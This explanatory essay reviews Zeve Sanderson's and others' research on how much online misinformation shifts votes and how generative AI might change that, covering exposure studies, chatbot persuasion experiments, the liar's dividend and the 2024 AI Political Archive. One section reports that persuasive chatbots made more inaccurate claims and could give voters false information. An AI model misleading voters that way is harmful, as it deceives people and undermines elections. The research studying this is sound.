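# Zeve Sanderson on generative AI, misinformation and elections

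## Zeve Sanderson and the evidence that online misinformation changes few votes

Zeve Sanderson studies social media and politics. He was the founding executive director of New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) but has since left the post. He and several co-authors have argued that public alarm about artificial intelligence (AI) and elections went beyond the evidence. They think falsehoods on social media have changed few votes so far, that AI could alter that, and that researchers lack the data to tell whether it has.

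The WashingTech Podcast (2022) listed his research interests as the spread and effects of harmful online speech and ways to test remedies for it. He was then finishing a dissertation at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, lists him as an adviser. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, described him as an affiliate in May 2025. In September 2025, Sanderson posted on Bluesky what he called "my last piece while at NYU". The center's *People* page now lists him as an alumnus and gives his job as Trust & Information Literacy Manager at Google. His main essays on AI and elections predate the move.

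The center grew out of an NYU laboratory founded in 2012 and received money from the Knight and Hewlett foundations, among others, according to CSMaP's *NYU Launches Center for Social Media and Politics* (2019). The Charles Koch Foundation, another supporter, identified the center's first leaders as the NYU professors Joshua Tucker, Jonathan Nagler and Richard Bonneau. The center's researchers combine experiments with analysis of very large sets of platform data. In January 2026 it became the Center for Social Media, AI, and Politics (CSMAP) because a growing part of its work no longer concerned social media alone, as *Introducing the Center for Social Media, AI, and Politics* explains.

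Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video that depicts a real person saying or doing something they did not. In public debate, people often confuse exposure with persuasion, which researchers measure separately. Exposure is how much of a given kind of content people see, which can be very little even if there are a million false posts. A persuasion effect is the change in belief, attitude or vote that seeing a message causes, and there may be none even when exposure is heavy.

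### How much false news people see

Sanderson, Tucker and the political scientist Solomon Messing make their case in *Misunderstood mechanics*, a January 2024 Brookings essay. They start with how little news of any kind most people see. They cite one estimate that the average American spends about 7.5 hours a day with media, with about 14% of that time on news, mostly on television. Another estimate is that news made up less than 7% of what the average adult American saw on Facebook in the months before the 2020 election. In a 2021 CSMaP study, 89% of the news links that people viewed on Facebook led to credible sources.

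Multiplying the two Facebook figures puts links to less credible news at under 1% of the average feed (11% of 7%). This is a rough estimate because the figures come from different studies. The 89% also describes publishers rather than stories, so it doesn't account for any misleading headlines in respectable newspapers or accurate stories on disreputable sites. Counting links also leaves out false claims typed into posts or pasted onto pictures.

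Sanderson and Scott Babwah Brennen, a policy researcher affiliated with the center, later cited a lower estimate in Noema's *We Failed The Misinformation Fight. Now What?* (2025), that fake news makes up 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet, or about 40 seconds of 7.5 hours. They add that the share rises to roughly 5–10% in studies that count everything from low-quality news sites, or that look at a single platform or type of media. The estimate can therefore vary more than thirtyfold depending on what a study counts. Even at the high end, false or unreliable news is a small part of what people see, but anyone who quotes the 0.15% figure should say what it counts.

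The same essay illustrates what researchers call the denominator problem, the habit of reporting a large number of bad posts without the total they belong to. Between 2015 and 2017, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization with close links to the state, put roughly 80,000 pieces of content on Facebook pages, and these reached an estimated 126 million users. Over about the same period, US users saw more than 11 trillion posts from Facebook pages.

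This comparison is a little unfair, because the 80,000 are posts published and the 11 trillion are posts seen, and thousands of people can see a single post. But even if each of the 126 million users saw 100 of the Russian posts, which is surely too many, that would make 12.6 billion views, still only about 0.1% of the total.

### Who sees it and who believes it

Exposure to false news varies so much between people that an average can mislead. In a study of Twitter in 2016 that the Brookings essay cites, 1% of users accounted for 80% of the exposure to fake news, and 0.1% of users did 80% of the sharing. Users in that top 1% therefore saw, on average, 80 times the overall average amount, while everyone else saw about a fifth of it. In a CSMaP study of Facebook, more than 90% of respondents shared no links to fake news sites during the election period.

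Sanderson and his co-authors find this reassuring about votes, because the heavy consumers of misinformation are mostly partisans who have already chosen a side. They allow that it may still matter for polarization and extremism. That seems right, since a few thousand people who act on a false story, for instance by threatening election workers, can do damage even if no votes change.

Most studies of how news stories spread measure whether people see a story, not whether they believe it. Sanderson co-wrote a paper that tries to measure both, *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform* (Tokita, Aslett and colleagues, 2024). The team studied 139 of the most popular news articles published between November 2019 and February 2020. They drew these from five streams of mainstream and fringe outlets, using a selection rule fixed in advance so that nobody could pick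 convenient examples. Six professional fact-checkers rated each article within 48 hours of publication, and judged 102 true and 37 false or misleading.

Meanwhile the researchers traced who had shared each article on Twitter and who followed the sharers, and estimated the political ideology of all these users from the accounts they were connected to. They also asked a panel of about 90 Americans per article whether it was true. For each article *j* they then computed

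$r_j = \sum_i x_{ij}\,p_{ij}$

where $x_{ij}$ is the number of exposed users in ideological group *i* and $p_{ij}$ is the share of survey respondents in that group who believed the article. If 100 liberals and 100 conservatives see a story, and 40% of liberals and 10% of conservatives in the survey believe it, the method counts 50 "receptive" users out of 200.

The 37 false articles produced about 16.5 million potential exposures, of which 5.8 million, or roughly one in three, involved a user inclined to believe the article. The 102 true articles produced 492 million, of which 375 million, or about three in four, involved such a user. True news therefore had some 65 times as many potential exposures among users inclined to believe it as false news did.

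Despite the concentration figures, most users exposed to the false articles were not ideologically extreme. The users likely to believe the articles were closer to the ends of the ideological spectrum, mainly because people believed stories that suited their own side. A popular false story may therefore reach many people who aren't partisans but convince few of them.

Tokita and colleagues acknowledge their assumptions. Twitter did not disclose who saw which post, so they treated every follower of a sharer as exposed, which gives an upper limit on exposure. They predicted belief from ideology alone. They studied only very popular articles, which probably cross political lines more than ordinary ones do. "Receptive" means likely to believe an article, which does not show that the article changed the person's mind, let alone their vote.

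They also simulated how a platform could respond. Receptive users encounter false stories early, with the average false article reaching half of its receptive audience within three hours. If Twitter had made flagged posts 75% less visible from the first moment, exposure among receptive users would have fallen by about 68%. If it had waited more than ten hours, the reduction would have been 25% or less. Fact-check labels produced a reduction of at most 22%.

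### Whether it changes votes

The last step in the argument is that most Americans decide early. Sanderson, Messing and Tucker suggest that perhaps 90% already knew in January 2024 which party's presidential candidate they would vote for. They offer this figure as a plausible guess. For direct evidence, they cite a CSMaP study co-written by Tucker but not Sanderson.

In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) followed 1,496 American Twitter users through the 2016 campaign. They surveyed the users in April and just before the election, and obtained a report of how each voted. They then matched the answers to the posts in each person's feed to see whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had moved toward Donald Trump.

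In the final month the average respondent's feed held about 4 posts a day from Russian accounts, against 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The average overstates what most respondents had in their feeds, since the median was zero. One percent of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, so if the posts were meant to win over Clinton voters, they mostly reached other people.

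The researchers estimated that exposure was associated with a change of −0.18 percentage points in support for Trump, which is indistinguishable from zero. The estimate was −0.4 on a broader measure that also counted people who moved to a third party or didn't vote. Changes in opinion on eight policy issues were about as small.

If Twitter users voted at the same rate as everyone else, even an effect at the top of the study's 90% interval would not have changed the result in Wisconsin, which Trump won by 0.77 points. The interval around the vote estimate runs from −1.15 to +0.78 points, but the estimate concerns only Twitter users, about a fifth of American adults. A voter who switches from Clinton to Trump moves the margin by two votes, so an effect of 0.78 points among Twitter users would have moved the overall margin by about a third of a point (0.78 × 0.21 × 2), less than half of Trump's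 lead. Michigan and Pennsylvania were closer, but those two states alone would not have given Clinton the presidency.

The study has other limits, most of which Eady and colleagues name. Nobody assigned people to see Russian posts, so the study cannot show cause. The estimates depend heavily on the few users who saw very many posts, and those users were strong Republicans. A campaign that reached undecided voters might have had more effect. The data leave out images and video, other platforms, and the hacking of political opponents' files. They also don't cover how the reaction to the campaign affected Americans' trust in their elections.

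Experiments can settle the question of cause, at least for their participants. The largest set comes from the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, a collaboration between Meta and outside academics that Tucker co-led. Sanderson was not among its authors. In one experiment, which Andrew Guess and colleagues published in Science in 2023, thousands of consenting users saw their feeds in chronological order for three months instead of the order chosen by Meta's algorithm. They saw more content from untrustworthy sources as a result, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. The Brookings essay relies on these studies for its claim that altering the algorithm did not change attitudes and beliefs.

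A later paper from the project, published by Hunt Allcott and colleagues in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2024, gives more direct evidence about votes. The researchers paid some users to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election. The effects on polarization were close to zero. Leaving Facebook may have slightly lowered self-reported votes for Trump, but the estimate missed the significance threshold the researchers had set beforehand. This is weak evidence of an effect, but it also means the study shouldn't be cited as proof that there was none.

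These experiments support only limited conclusions. They altered or removed whole feeds, so they did not isolate the effect of false stories. Three months is also short compared with the years over which people form political loyalties. And when one person's feed changes, everyone else's stays the same, and candidates and journalists remain adapted to social media. The experiments therefore cannot show what an election would look like if nobody had these platforms.

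Research elsewhere has mostly found similar results. Before Brazil's 2022 election, researchers at CSMaP had people give up WhatsApp content, mainly images, audio and video. Participants recalled fewer false rumors and, to a lesser degree, less true news, but their attitudes did not change. *From Panic to Policy* (2024), an article on foreign propaganda, likewise notes that recent studies have failed to establish any "uniform" causal link between online media and major changes in attitudes and behavior. The word "uniform" leaves room for effects on some people in some settings, and researchers may already have found one. CSMaP's *News & Commentary* page notes a 2025 *Science* article whose title reports that reranking hostile partisan posts in feeds alters affective polarization, meaning dislike of the other side. For most partisans, though, disliking the other party more would not change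 their vote.

### Small effects and close races

This evidence does not rule out misinformation deciding an election. Sanderson, Messing and Tucker acknowledge in a footnote that when an electorate is evenly split, something that sways very few people can still change the result.

A false story can decide a close election even if its average effect is too small for a study to detect. In a hypothetical state election, five million people vote and candidate A is on course to win by 8,000 votes. A false story about A reaches 500,000 of them, and one in a hundred switches from A to B. Those 5,000 switched votes move the margin by 10,000, so B wins by 2,000. Averaged over all voters, the story changed one vote in a thousand. A study as precise as the one on Russian posts, whose interval was almost two points wide, would not have detected that effect.

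However, this calculation gives no special reason to fear false stories, because in a race that close, rain in one city or a clumsy debate answer could also change the result. One in a hundred is also a high estimate. Eady and colleagues cite a shift of about 0.7 points in earlier research on Facebook ads and campaign videos, and treat it as a likely upper limit on the effect of the Russian posts. Falsehoods about B would also move some votes in the other direction. I therefore think the evidence is good support for the claim that misinformation changes few votes, but it doesn't show that misinformation could never change enough votes to decide an election.

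The prevalence figures have another gap, which may matter more. They mostly count false stories or unreliable sites, so they can miss accurate stories that mislead. In a 2024 Science paper on COVID-19 vaccines, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand combined experiments on how headlines affect willingness to get vaccinated with Facebook data on how many people saw some 13,000 vaccine-related links. Per view, the stories that fact-checkers had flagged did more harm, but few people saw them. Unflagged stories that encouraged doubt, such as reports of rare deaths after vaccination, had an estimated 46 times the total impact because so many more people saw them.

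Party loyalty probably makes a vote harder to shift than an intention to get vaccinated. But an election could produce a similar story, such as a reliable publisher's true report of one misprinted batch of ballots under a headline that hints at a stolen election. A study that sorts links by the publisher's reliability would count that story as credible news, among the 89%.

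## How generative AI could make election misinformation more harmful

In their January 2024 Brookings essay, Sanderson, Messing and Tucker say they think many of the fears about AI and misinformation are overblown, but that AI could still change how people make and spread misinformation enough to do real harm. They say both sides of the debate may be right. Some people expected AI to bring a flood of falsehoods in that year's many elections, while others agreed that there might be more falsehoods but doubted they would have much effect.

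They describe three ways this harm could happen. AI could make misinformation more plentiful and more persuasive. Feeds like TikTok's could carry it to people who are open to persuasion. And worry about fakes could erode trust, which would help politicians who want to dismiss true evidence. They offer these as possibilities for researchers to test. Researchers have since done a lot of work on AI's persuasiveness, some on false claims that real evidence is fake, and much less on the feeds.

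### The lottery-ticket argument

Most false stories reach only a handful of people. The essay compares them to lottery tickets, arguing that anyone who puts out enough of them will eventually have one that spreads widely.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose each false item has a 1 in 10,000 chance of spreading widely, whatever happens to the others. The chance that at least one of *n* items succeeds is then

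$1 - (1 - 1/10{,}000)^n$

If each item has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a group that posts 1,000 items has about a 10% chance of at least one success. If AI lets the group post 50,000, the chance rises to about 99%, and the group can expect around five successes.

This calculation assumes that each item's chance of success stays the same however many items there are, but false stories compete for people's limited time. If 50,000 items had to share the attention that 1,000 used to get, each would have a 1 in 500,000 chance, and the chance of at least one success would again be about 10%. The true figure is probably between the two estimates, since new falsehoods can also take attention from ordinary posts. The items also aren't independent, because one operator's posts often come from the same accounts, and a platform that removes those accounts stops all their posts at once.

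The chance of "at least one" success is also a poor measure, because some false stories spread widely in every election, so that chance was close to 100% before generative AI existed. A more useful measure is how many extra successes AI produces and how many people see them. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* supports the essay's focus on rare successes. It argues that the most widely seen posts can reach an audience tens or hundreds of times the usual size, while very few messages are that much more persuasive than average. By that reasoning, though, having a large audience may matter more than having AI to write posts.

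Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful about this mechanism as a whole. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, they predict that most people will continue to consume little political news, no matter how much AI produces. They expect AI to matter more in other ways, such as by helping groups with few resources produce content.

### How persuasive AI is

The essay also suggests that AI could tailor falsehoods to their audience. The largest test of AI persuasion so far, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that tailoring adds little to its persuasiveness. The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, the software behind chatbots. Each conversation covered one of 707 political issues and lasted about nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political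 statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

The average setup moved opinion by 9.4 points, and the most persuasive one by an estimated 15.9 points. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence helped more, making it 27% more persuasive than when it was simply told to persuade.

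The models became less accurate as they made more claims. About 30% of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive setups, compared with 16% on average. But when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive, so the falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making more claims. A propagandist may gain little by telling a chatbot to lie, and chatbots may give voters false information without being told to.

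Most misinformation is a post or a video rather than a conversation. The same study also tested 200-word messages written by AI, and found that conversation was 41% more persuasive than the messages with one model and 52% more persuasive with another. This implies that the messages still moved opinion by about seven points.

People are harder to persuade about candidates than about policies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reviews experiments by Lin and colleagues in which a chatbot argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. The chatbot raised support for its candidate by around 2–3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the 2,306 American participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

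Someone can warm to a candidate by three points on that scale and still vote for the other one, so a point is not equivalent to a percentage point of the vote. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports a more direct figure from David Rand, a senior author: about one in 25 American participants said their voting intention had changed. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, about one in ten said so.

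The team also tested AI persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, and the effect reached double digits. Most voters probably had firmer views on Trump than on psychedelics. If that explains the difference, AI persuasion is a bigger concern in contests that voters know little about.

Two follow-ups from 2026 complicate these results. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters who could win prizes of up to £1,000. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. This advantage disappeared when the researchers made AI write at human length and speed, which again suggests that the advantage comes from how much AI writes.

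They surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. A chat in January might therefore retain about a seventh of its effect by November, though a campaign could talk to the same voter again in October.

The other follow-up, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), tested whether British adults would sign real petitions after talking with an AI. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already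 did. Election studies that measure only whether people change their minds could therefore miss an effect on turnout, although signing a petition takes much less effort than voting.

### From a paid survey to a campaign

The people in these experiments were taking paid surveys, whereas a campaign has to get voters to start a conversation with a chatbot and stay in it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) distinguish between receiving a message ("receive") and being persuaded by it ("accept"). They conclude that campaigns can scale up their traditional methods much more easily than chatbots, and that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial persuasion threat. They expect the risk to grow as more people use chatbots.

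Suppose a campaign wants to reach a million voters, and 1% of them finish a chat with its bot. If one in 25 of those 10,000 people switches sides, as in Rand's figure, the campaign gains 400 voters. An advertisement that reaches half the million and switches only one viewer in 500 gains 1,000. The chatbot is 20 times as persuasive per person and still loses. It would draw level if 2.5% of voters finished the chat, so the result depends heavily on a number that persuasion experiments don't measure. (Apart from the one in 25, these figures are invented.)

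In the experiments, participants heard one side for several minutes with nobody to answer it. In a real campaign, voters also hear from opponents, who can attack the bot itself. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment on such attacks.

Still, reaching people may be getting easier. Campaigns already send billions of text messages in each election cycle, and some reportedly use AI to hold conversations with voters, as Hackenburg and colleagues note in their paper on expert persuaders. Hundreds of millions of people also use chatbots every week without any campaign asking them to.

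### Feeds that reach beyond a user's network

The Brookings authors explain that what people saw on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter depended largely on the accounts they followed. People tend to follow others like themselves, so a false story usually reached people already sympathetic to it. TikTok's "For You" page recommends videos from outside a user's network, so a false video can reach people who would never have followed its maker. The authors add that TikTok's users are younger and may care less about politics, that young people are more likely to believe misinformation, and that older platforms have begun to copy TikTok.

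Strangers may also be less inclined to believe the video. Suppose 1,000 people see it through accounts they follow, 50 of them are undecided voters, and 60% of every group believes it. It convinces 600 people, 30 of them undecided. Now suppose a feed shows it to 1,000 strangers, 200 of them undecided, and only 30% of every group believes it. The number of believers falls to 300, but the number who are undecided doubles to 60. The essay gives no such figures, but its argument requires the increase in undecided viewers to outweigh the drop in belief, as it does here.

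Whether this happens is still largely a guess. The authors ask whether TikTok might make misinformation more effective, but cite no count of false videos there. Older research gives some reason not to assume that it does. The false articles that Tokita and colleagues tracked on Twitter mostly reached people who were not ideologically extreme, even without a feed like TikTok's, but probably convinced few of them. In the 2020 experiment, chronological feeds showed people more untrustworthy content than Meta's algorithm did, so recommendation systems don't always favor falsehoods. Neither study covered TikTok or AI-made video.

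### Lost trust and the liar's dividend

The third route is public fear of AI misinformation, which could do harm even if no one believed a fake. In a poll that the essay cites, 53% of Americans expected AI misinformation to affect who won the 2024 presidential election, though there was no evidence at the time that it would. The authors worry that such fears reduce trust and create a "liar's dividend", the benefit a public figure gains by calling true evidence fake when people know that fakes are common. They point out that Elon Musk and defendants from the January 6 riot had already suggested in court that video evidence might be AI-made.

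The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from falsely claiming that real scandals are fake, in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Some participants read about offensive or embarrassing remarks that one of four politicians, two from each party, had really made, and others watched the remarks on video. The researchers then showed some participants an invented reply in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake.

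Falsely calling a report fake helped politicians when the report was text. In the first experiment, about 44% of readers declined to support a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32–34% when the politician called the report fake. Even supporters of the other party became slightly less opposed. When the report was a video, the lie worked in only one of four tests, in November 2022, when the politician also blamed political opponents. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) write in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* that politicians of either party can benefit.

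Two other results make the finding less alarming. Calling a true story fake did not work significantly better than simply denying it, so part of the liar's dividend may be the benefit liars have always gotten from denial. It also did not lower trust in the media compared with staying silent, so these experiments don't support the essay's broader worry about trust. However, they tested the effect of a single claim, not of years of such claims.

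The video result may be out of date. The last of these experiments took place in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and people have seen far more convincing fakes since. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports a newer experiment, run in early 2024 with 182 people in Germany, most of them students. The researchers showed them real clips of two American state politicians slurring their words, and told them that the speakers were allegedly drunk. Participants rated the politicians' leadership ability at 4.4 and 4.1 on a seven-point scale when the politicians claimed the video was a deepfake, and at about 3.0 when they apologized.

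Some of this large gap must come from the apology itself, which confirmed that the politician had done wrong. The experiment did not include a politician who stayed silent for comparison. The researchers attribute only about a sixth of the gap to people believing that the video was fake. Few Germans have any prior opinion of a Texas state legislator, while American voters know their presidential candidates well.

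### Looking it up

Teachers, governments and social media companies have long advised people to look up stories they doubt. Sanderson, Kevin Aslett and colleagues tested that advice in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, published in Nature in 2023. Across five studies, people who searched online about a false or misleading article became more likely to call it true. As in the study of Twitter exposure, six professional fact-checkers judged popular articles soon after publication.

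| Study | Design | People who rated false articles | Rise in share calling a false article true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searchers compared with non-searchers, within 48 hours of publication | 1,748 | 5.7 points |
| 2 | Same people before and after searching, within 48 hours | 1,010 | 7.1 points |
| 3 | As in study 2, three to six months after publication | 982 | 6.6 points |
| 4 | As in study 2, COVID-19 articles only, within 72 hours | 386 | 6.7 points |
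| 5 | Searchers compared with non-searchers, with search results recorded | 1,072 | 10.7 points |

In the first four studies, searching online raised the chance of believing a false article by about a fifth. In study 2, 17.6% of those who had rightly called an article false or misleading changed their answer to "true" after searching, while 5.8% of those who had believed it changed to "false or misleading".

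The proposed explanation is a data void, a topic on which a search engine has little reliable material to return. Fringe sites copy one another's stories, which reliable outlets often ignore, so a search for one of these stories finds several pages that seem to confirm it. In study 5, which used a browser extension to record Google's results, 38% of people who searched about false articles got at least one unreliable news source, compared with 15% for true articles.

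Search results depended heavily on wording. When people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned an unreliable source, compared with 21% of other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches with that phrase returned unreliable sources 63% of the time, while searches for "famine" without "engineered" never did.

Belief rose among people whose search results included a good share of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. This fits the explanation, but Aslett and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't proof, because people chose their own search terms and may have differed in other ways.

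Searching also raised belief in true articles, by 7.2 points in study 1 and 15 in study 5, so it would be wrong to tell people never to search. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports a small contrary result, in which 104 people found misleading videos less credible after searching, although they had doubted the videos to begin with.

Sanderson himself has drawn part of the link between this research and AI. The Brookings essay warns that telling people to "google the article" can backfire, and raises the question of whether teaching people to resist misinformation will work against AI-made falsehoods. It doesn't extend the finding about search to chatbots, which the five studies didn't test. A chatbot that searches the web could fall into the same data void if a user pastes in a fringe headline. But it can also weigh sources and tell the user that a claim is false, which a list of links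 cannot do. When it gets something wrong, users may not notice. In the experiments with expert persuaders, people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

People already ask chatbots about politics, as Hackenburg and colleagues note in the same paper, and some will presumably ask how to register or where to vote. Someone who is given the wrong registration deadline can miss the chance to vote without changing their mind, so this risk remains even if, as the evidence suggests, persuasion is hard. Researchers in the persuasion experiments checked chatbots' claims about policies and candidates, not voting procedures, so the experiments don't show how often chatbots get those procedures wrong.

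## What could be learned about AI in the 2024 election

*When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* (Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta, 2025) reports that six weeks before the 2024 US presidential election, more than half of Americans were very or extremely concerned that people would use AI to spread misleading information. By then, Sanderson's center was collecting examples of how campaigns and others actually used AI. The team later described building a complete collection as nearly impossible.

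### Building the archive

The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) launched its collection, the AI Political Archive, in July 2024. Its partners were the University of North Carolina's Center on Technology Policy, where Brennen then worked, and the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), whose members advise campaigns. In CSMaP's *Launching the AI Political Archive* (2024), Brennen argued that people should worry more about down-ballot races, those below the top of the ballot, because they get so little attention. The archive would therefore focus on state and local campaigns and include harmless uses of AI as well as malicious deepfakes.

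The partners hoped that consultants would submit their own work, since they know best how they made it. Members of the public could also submit ads and social media posts that they knew or suspected were AI-made. Researchers would check each submission and tag it by type of media, level of campaign and type of disclosure, according to the AAPC Foundation's *Academics and Political Consultants Team Up to Launch Groundbreaking Tool* (2024).

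Consultants sent in very little. Brennen and colleagues suspect the consultants didn't want to admit to using AI, which most voters view unfavorably. NYU research assistants did most of the collecting. They searched Meta's Ad Library and Google's Ads Transparency Center, which are public archives of political ads, for a small gray line reading "digitally created". Bulk exports of the ads' data left out this AI label, so the assistants had to look through the ads one at a time.

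They found 71 examples. Many had already made national news, such as Donald Trump's largely satirical AI images and a robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice. The less familiar cases came mostly from smaller races. County and state campaigns disclosed that they had used digital tools in video ads on Meta's platforms, and a congressional candidate used AI to lay different scenes over a video. A candidate for governor made deceptively altered images, and a political action committee used a deepfake in an attack ad on X. Someone reportedly drafted a voter pamphlet with a language model.

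Other trackers had similar trouble. Brennen and colleagues report that three, run by Wired, Rest of World and the German Marshall Fund, had fewer than 100 examples each. A Purdue University team's database had just under 500, but it included posts by ordinary users and went back to 2017. The counts are also hard to compare. Another article on the 2024 elections puts the German Marshall Fund's list at 133 entries, perhaps because it counts cases worldwide.

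### What a list of cases can show

A list like this is good evidence that a kind of use exists, but not of how common it is, because nobody knows how many ads and posts there were in total (the denominator problem). It also doesn't record how many people saw each ad or post.

The way the team found its examples also skews the list. Cases that reporters had already covered were the easiest to find, and in the ad libraries the assistants could find only labeled AI use. Advertisers who disclose AI use are presumably less likely to be trying to fool anyone, so searching for labels will tend to turn up the harmless cases. If most examples in such a collection are harmless, that is weak evidence about unlabeled ads.

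Much AI use also doesn't show up in ads. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites a 2026 AAPC survey in which 59% of consultants said they used AI at least weekly, but only 15% said generating creative content had been a valuable use of it.

Researchers could estimate the total number of cases by comparing lists from different trackers, but the estimate will be too low if the trackers rely on the same news coverage. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. In an invented example, if one tracker found 70 cases, another found 80, and 40 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 70 × 80 / 40, or 140. This assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. Shared news coverage would make the lists overlap more, which lowers the estimate, and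 both lists would miss any cases that no reporter noticed, even if there were a thousand of them.

### Was 2024 "the AI election that wasn't"?

Brennen and colleagues thought the early alarm about AI in the 2024 election had very little evidence behind it. They also thought it was hasty to call 2024 the "AI election that wasn't", or to say that political misinformation is not an AI problem, because there was too little data for firm conclusions.

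They wrote that the worst predictions clearly hadn't come true. They also reported a general consensus that AI had not been widely used to deceive voters in the general election, and said this largely matched what they saw in the archive. These findings left open the possibility of smaller effects.

One of the claims they called hasty comes from the title of *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, an article by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases in Wired's database of AI use in 2024 elections around the world, judged whether each was meant to deceive, and estimated what similar content would have cost without AI.

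Half of the cases, 39, were not deceptive. They included parodies, translated speeches, and a California candidate with laryngitis who openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Four of the 39 deceptive cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces. The authors estimated that people could have made something similar to each deceptive case without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars. For example, a voice impersonator could have recorded the Biden robocall. They also cite the News Literacy Project, which found that "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or miscaptioned videos, were seven times as common as AI content in the election misinformation it documented.

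They argue that demand for misinformation matters more than supply. People look for stories that fit what they already believe, and those stories don't need to be well made. More fakes would mostly compete for the attention of the same partisans.

The finding that half the cases were harmless depends on what got into the database. Reporters may prefer stories about deception, which would make AI use look worse than it was. But the database can't include fakes that nobody detected, which would make AI use look better than it was. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may be missing many entries, but point out that other lists were also short.

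The cost argument has a different weakness: it is based on the price of a single fake. A few hundred dollars is trivial for a presidential campaign but could matter to a candidate for county office, and 1,000 fakes at $300 each would cost $300,000. The authors would reply that distribution is the real obstacle and that AI doesn't make it cheaper, which is a better argument than the one about production costs, at least for fakes that nobody pays to promote.

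*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviewed a wider range of evidence, some of which gives AI content as a share of a known total. In a study of WhatsApp in India, fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral messages, or about 1%, contained AI-generated content. Meta reported that AI accounted for less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms during the 2024 elections. At the fact-checking organization Logically Facts, about 23 of 1,695 fact-checks (1.35%) involved AI.

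These figures are more useful than a bare list, but they are only shares of what went viral or what fact-checkers chose to examine. They also leave out AI use that nobody recognized. Some of the evidence in the review overlaps. Simon and Altay cite Kapoor and Narayanan, who relied on Wired's list, and both pairs cite the News Literacy Project.

They also cite Brennen and colleagues for the statement that there was no widespread use of AI to deceive voters, and present it as the finding of a manual analysis of the two ad libraries. In the original article, the statement describes a general consensus based on "glimpses", and the article's main point is that the data are too thin. Someone who read only the review would think the archive had settled more than it did.

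### Whether the skeptics need a full count

Simon and Altay also argue that mass persuasion is hard whatever tools a campaign uses. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 40 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Their nine new experiments gave the same average. In another study, an eight-month social media campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters had only small effects on turnout. When researchers removed political ads from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, they found no effect on turnout or on how people felt about the candidates.

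If this research applies to AI content, the skeptics can rule out a large national effect without a full count. Suppose AI fakes reached all 150 million voters in an election and changed one vote in 2,000, always in the same direction. That would be 75,000 votes. A tracker that missed nine-tenths of the fakes would not affect this figure, which already assumes that everyone saw them. An effect that small could matter only in a very close race. (The one in 2,000 is a guess, but field experiments that average zero don't suggest a much larger number.)

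Simon and Altay also argue, less convincingly, that a large effect would have left traces, such as gaps between the polls and the result. If fakes had changed people's minds in September, the October polls would have picked up the change, leaving no gap. Only persuasion in the last few days would create one, and polls often miss by a few points anyway.

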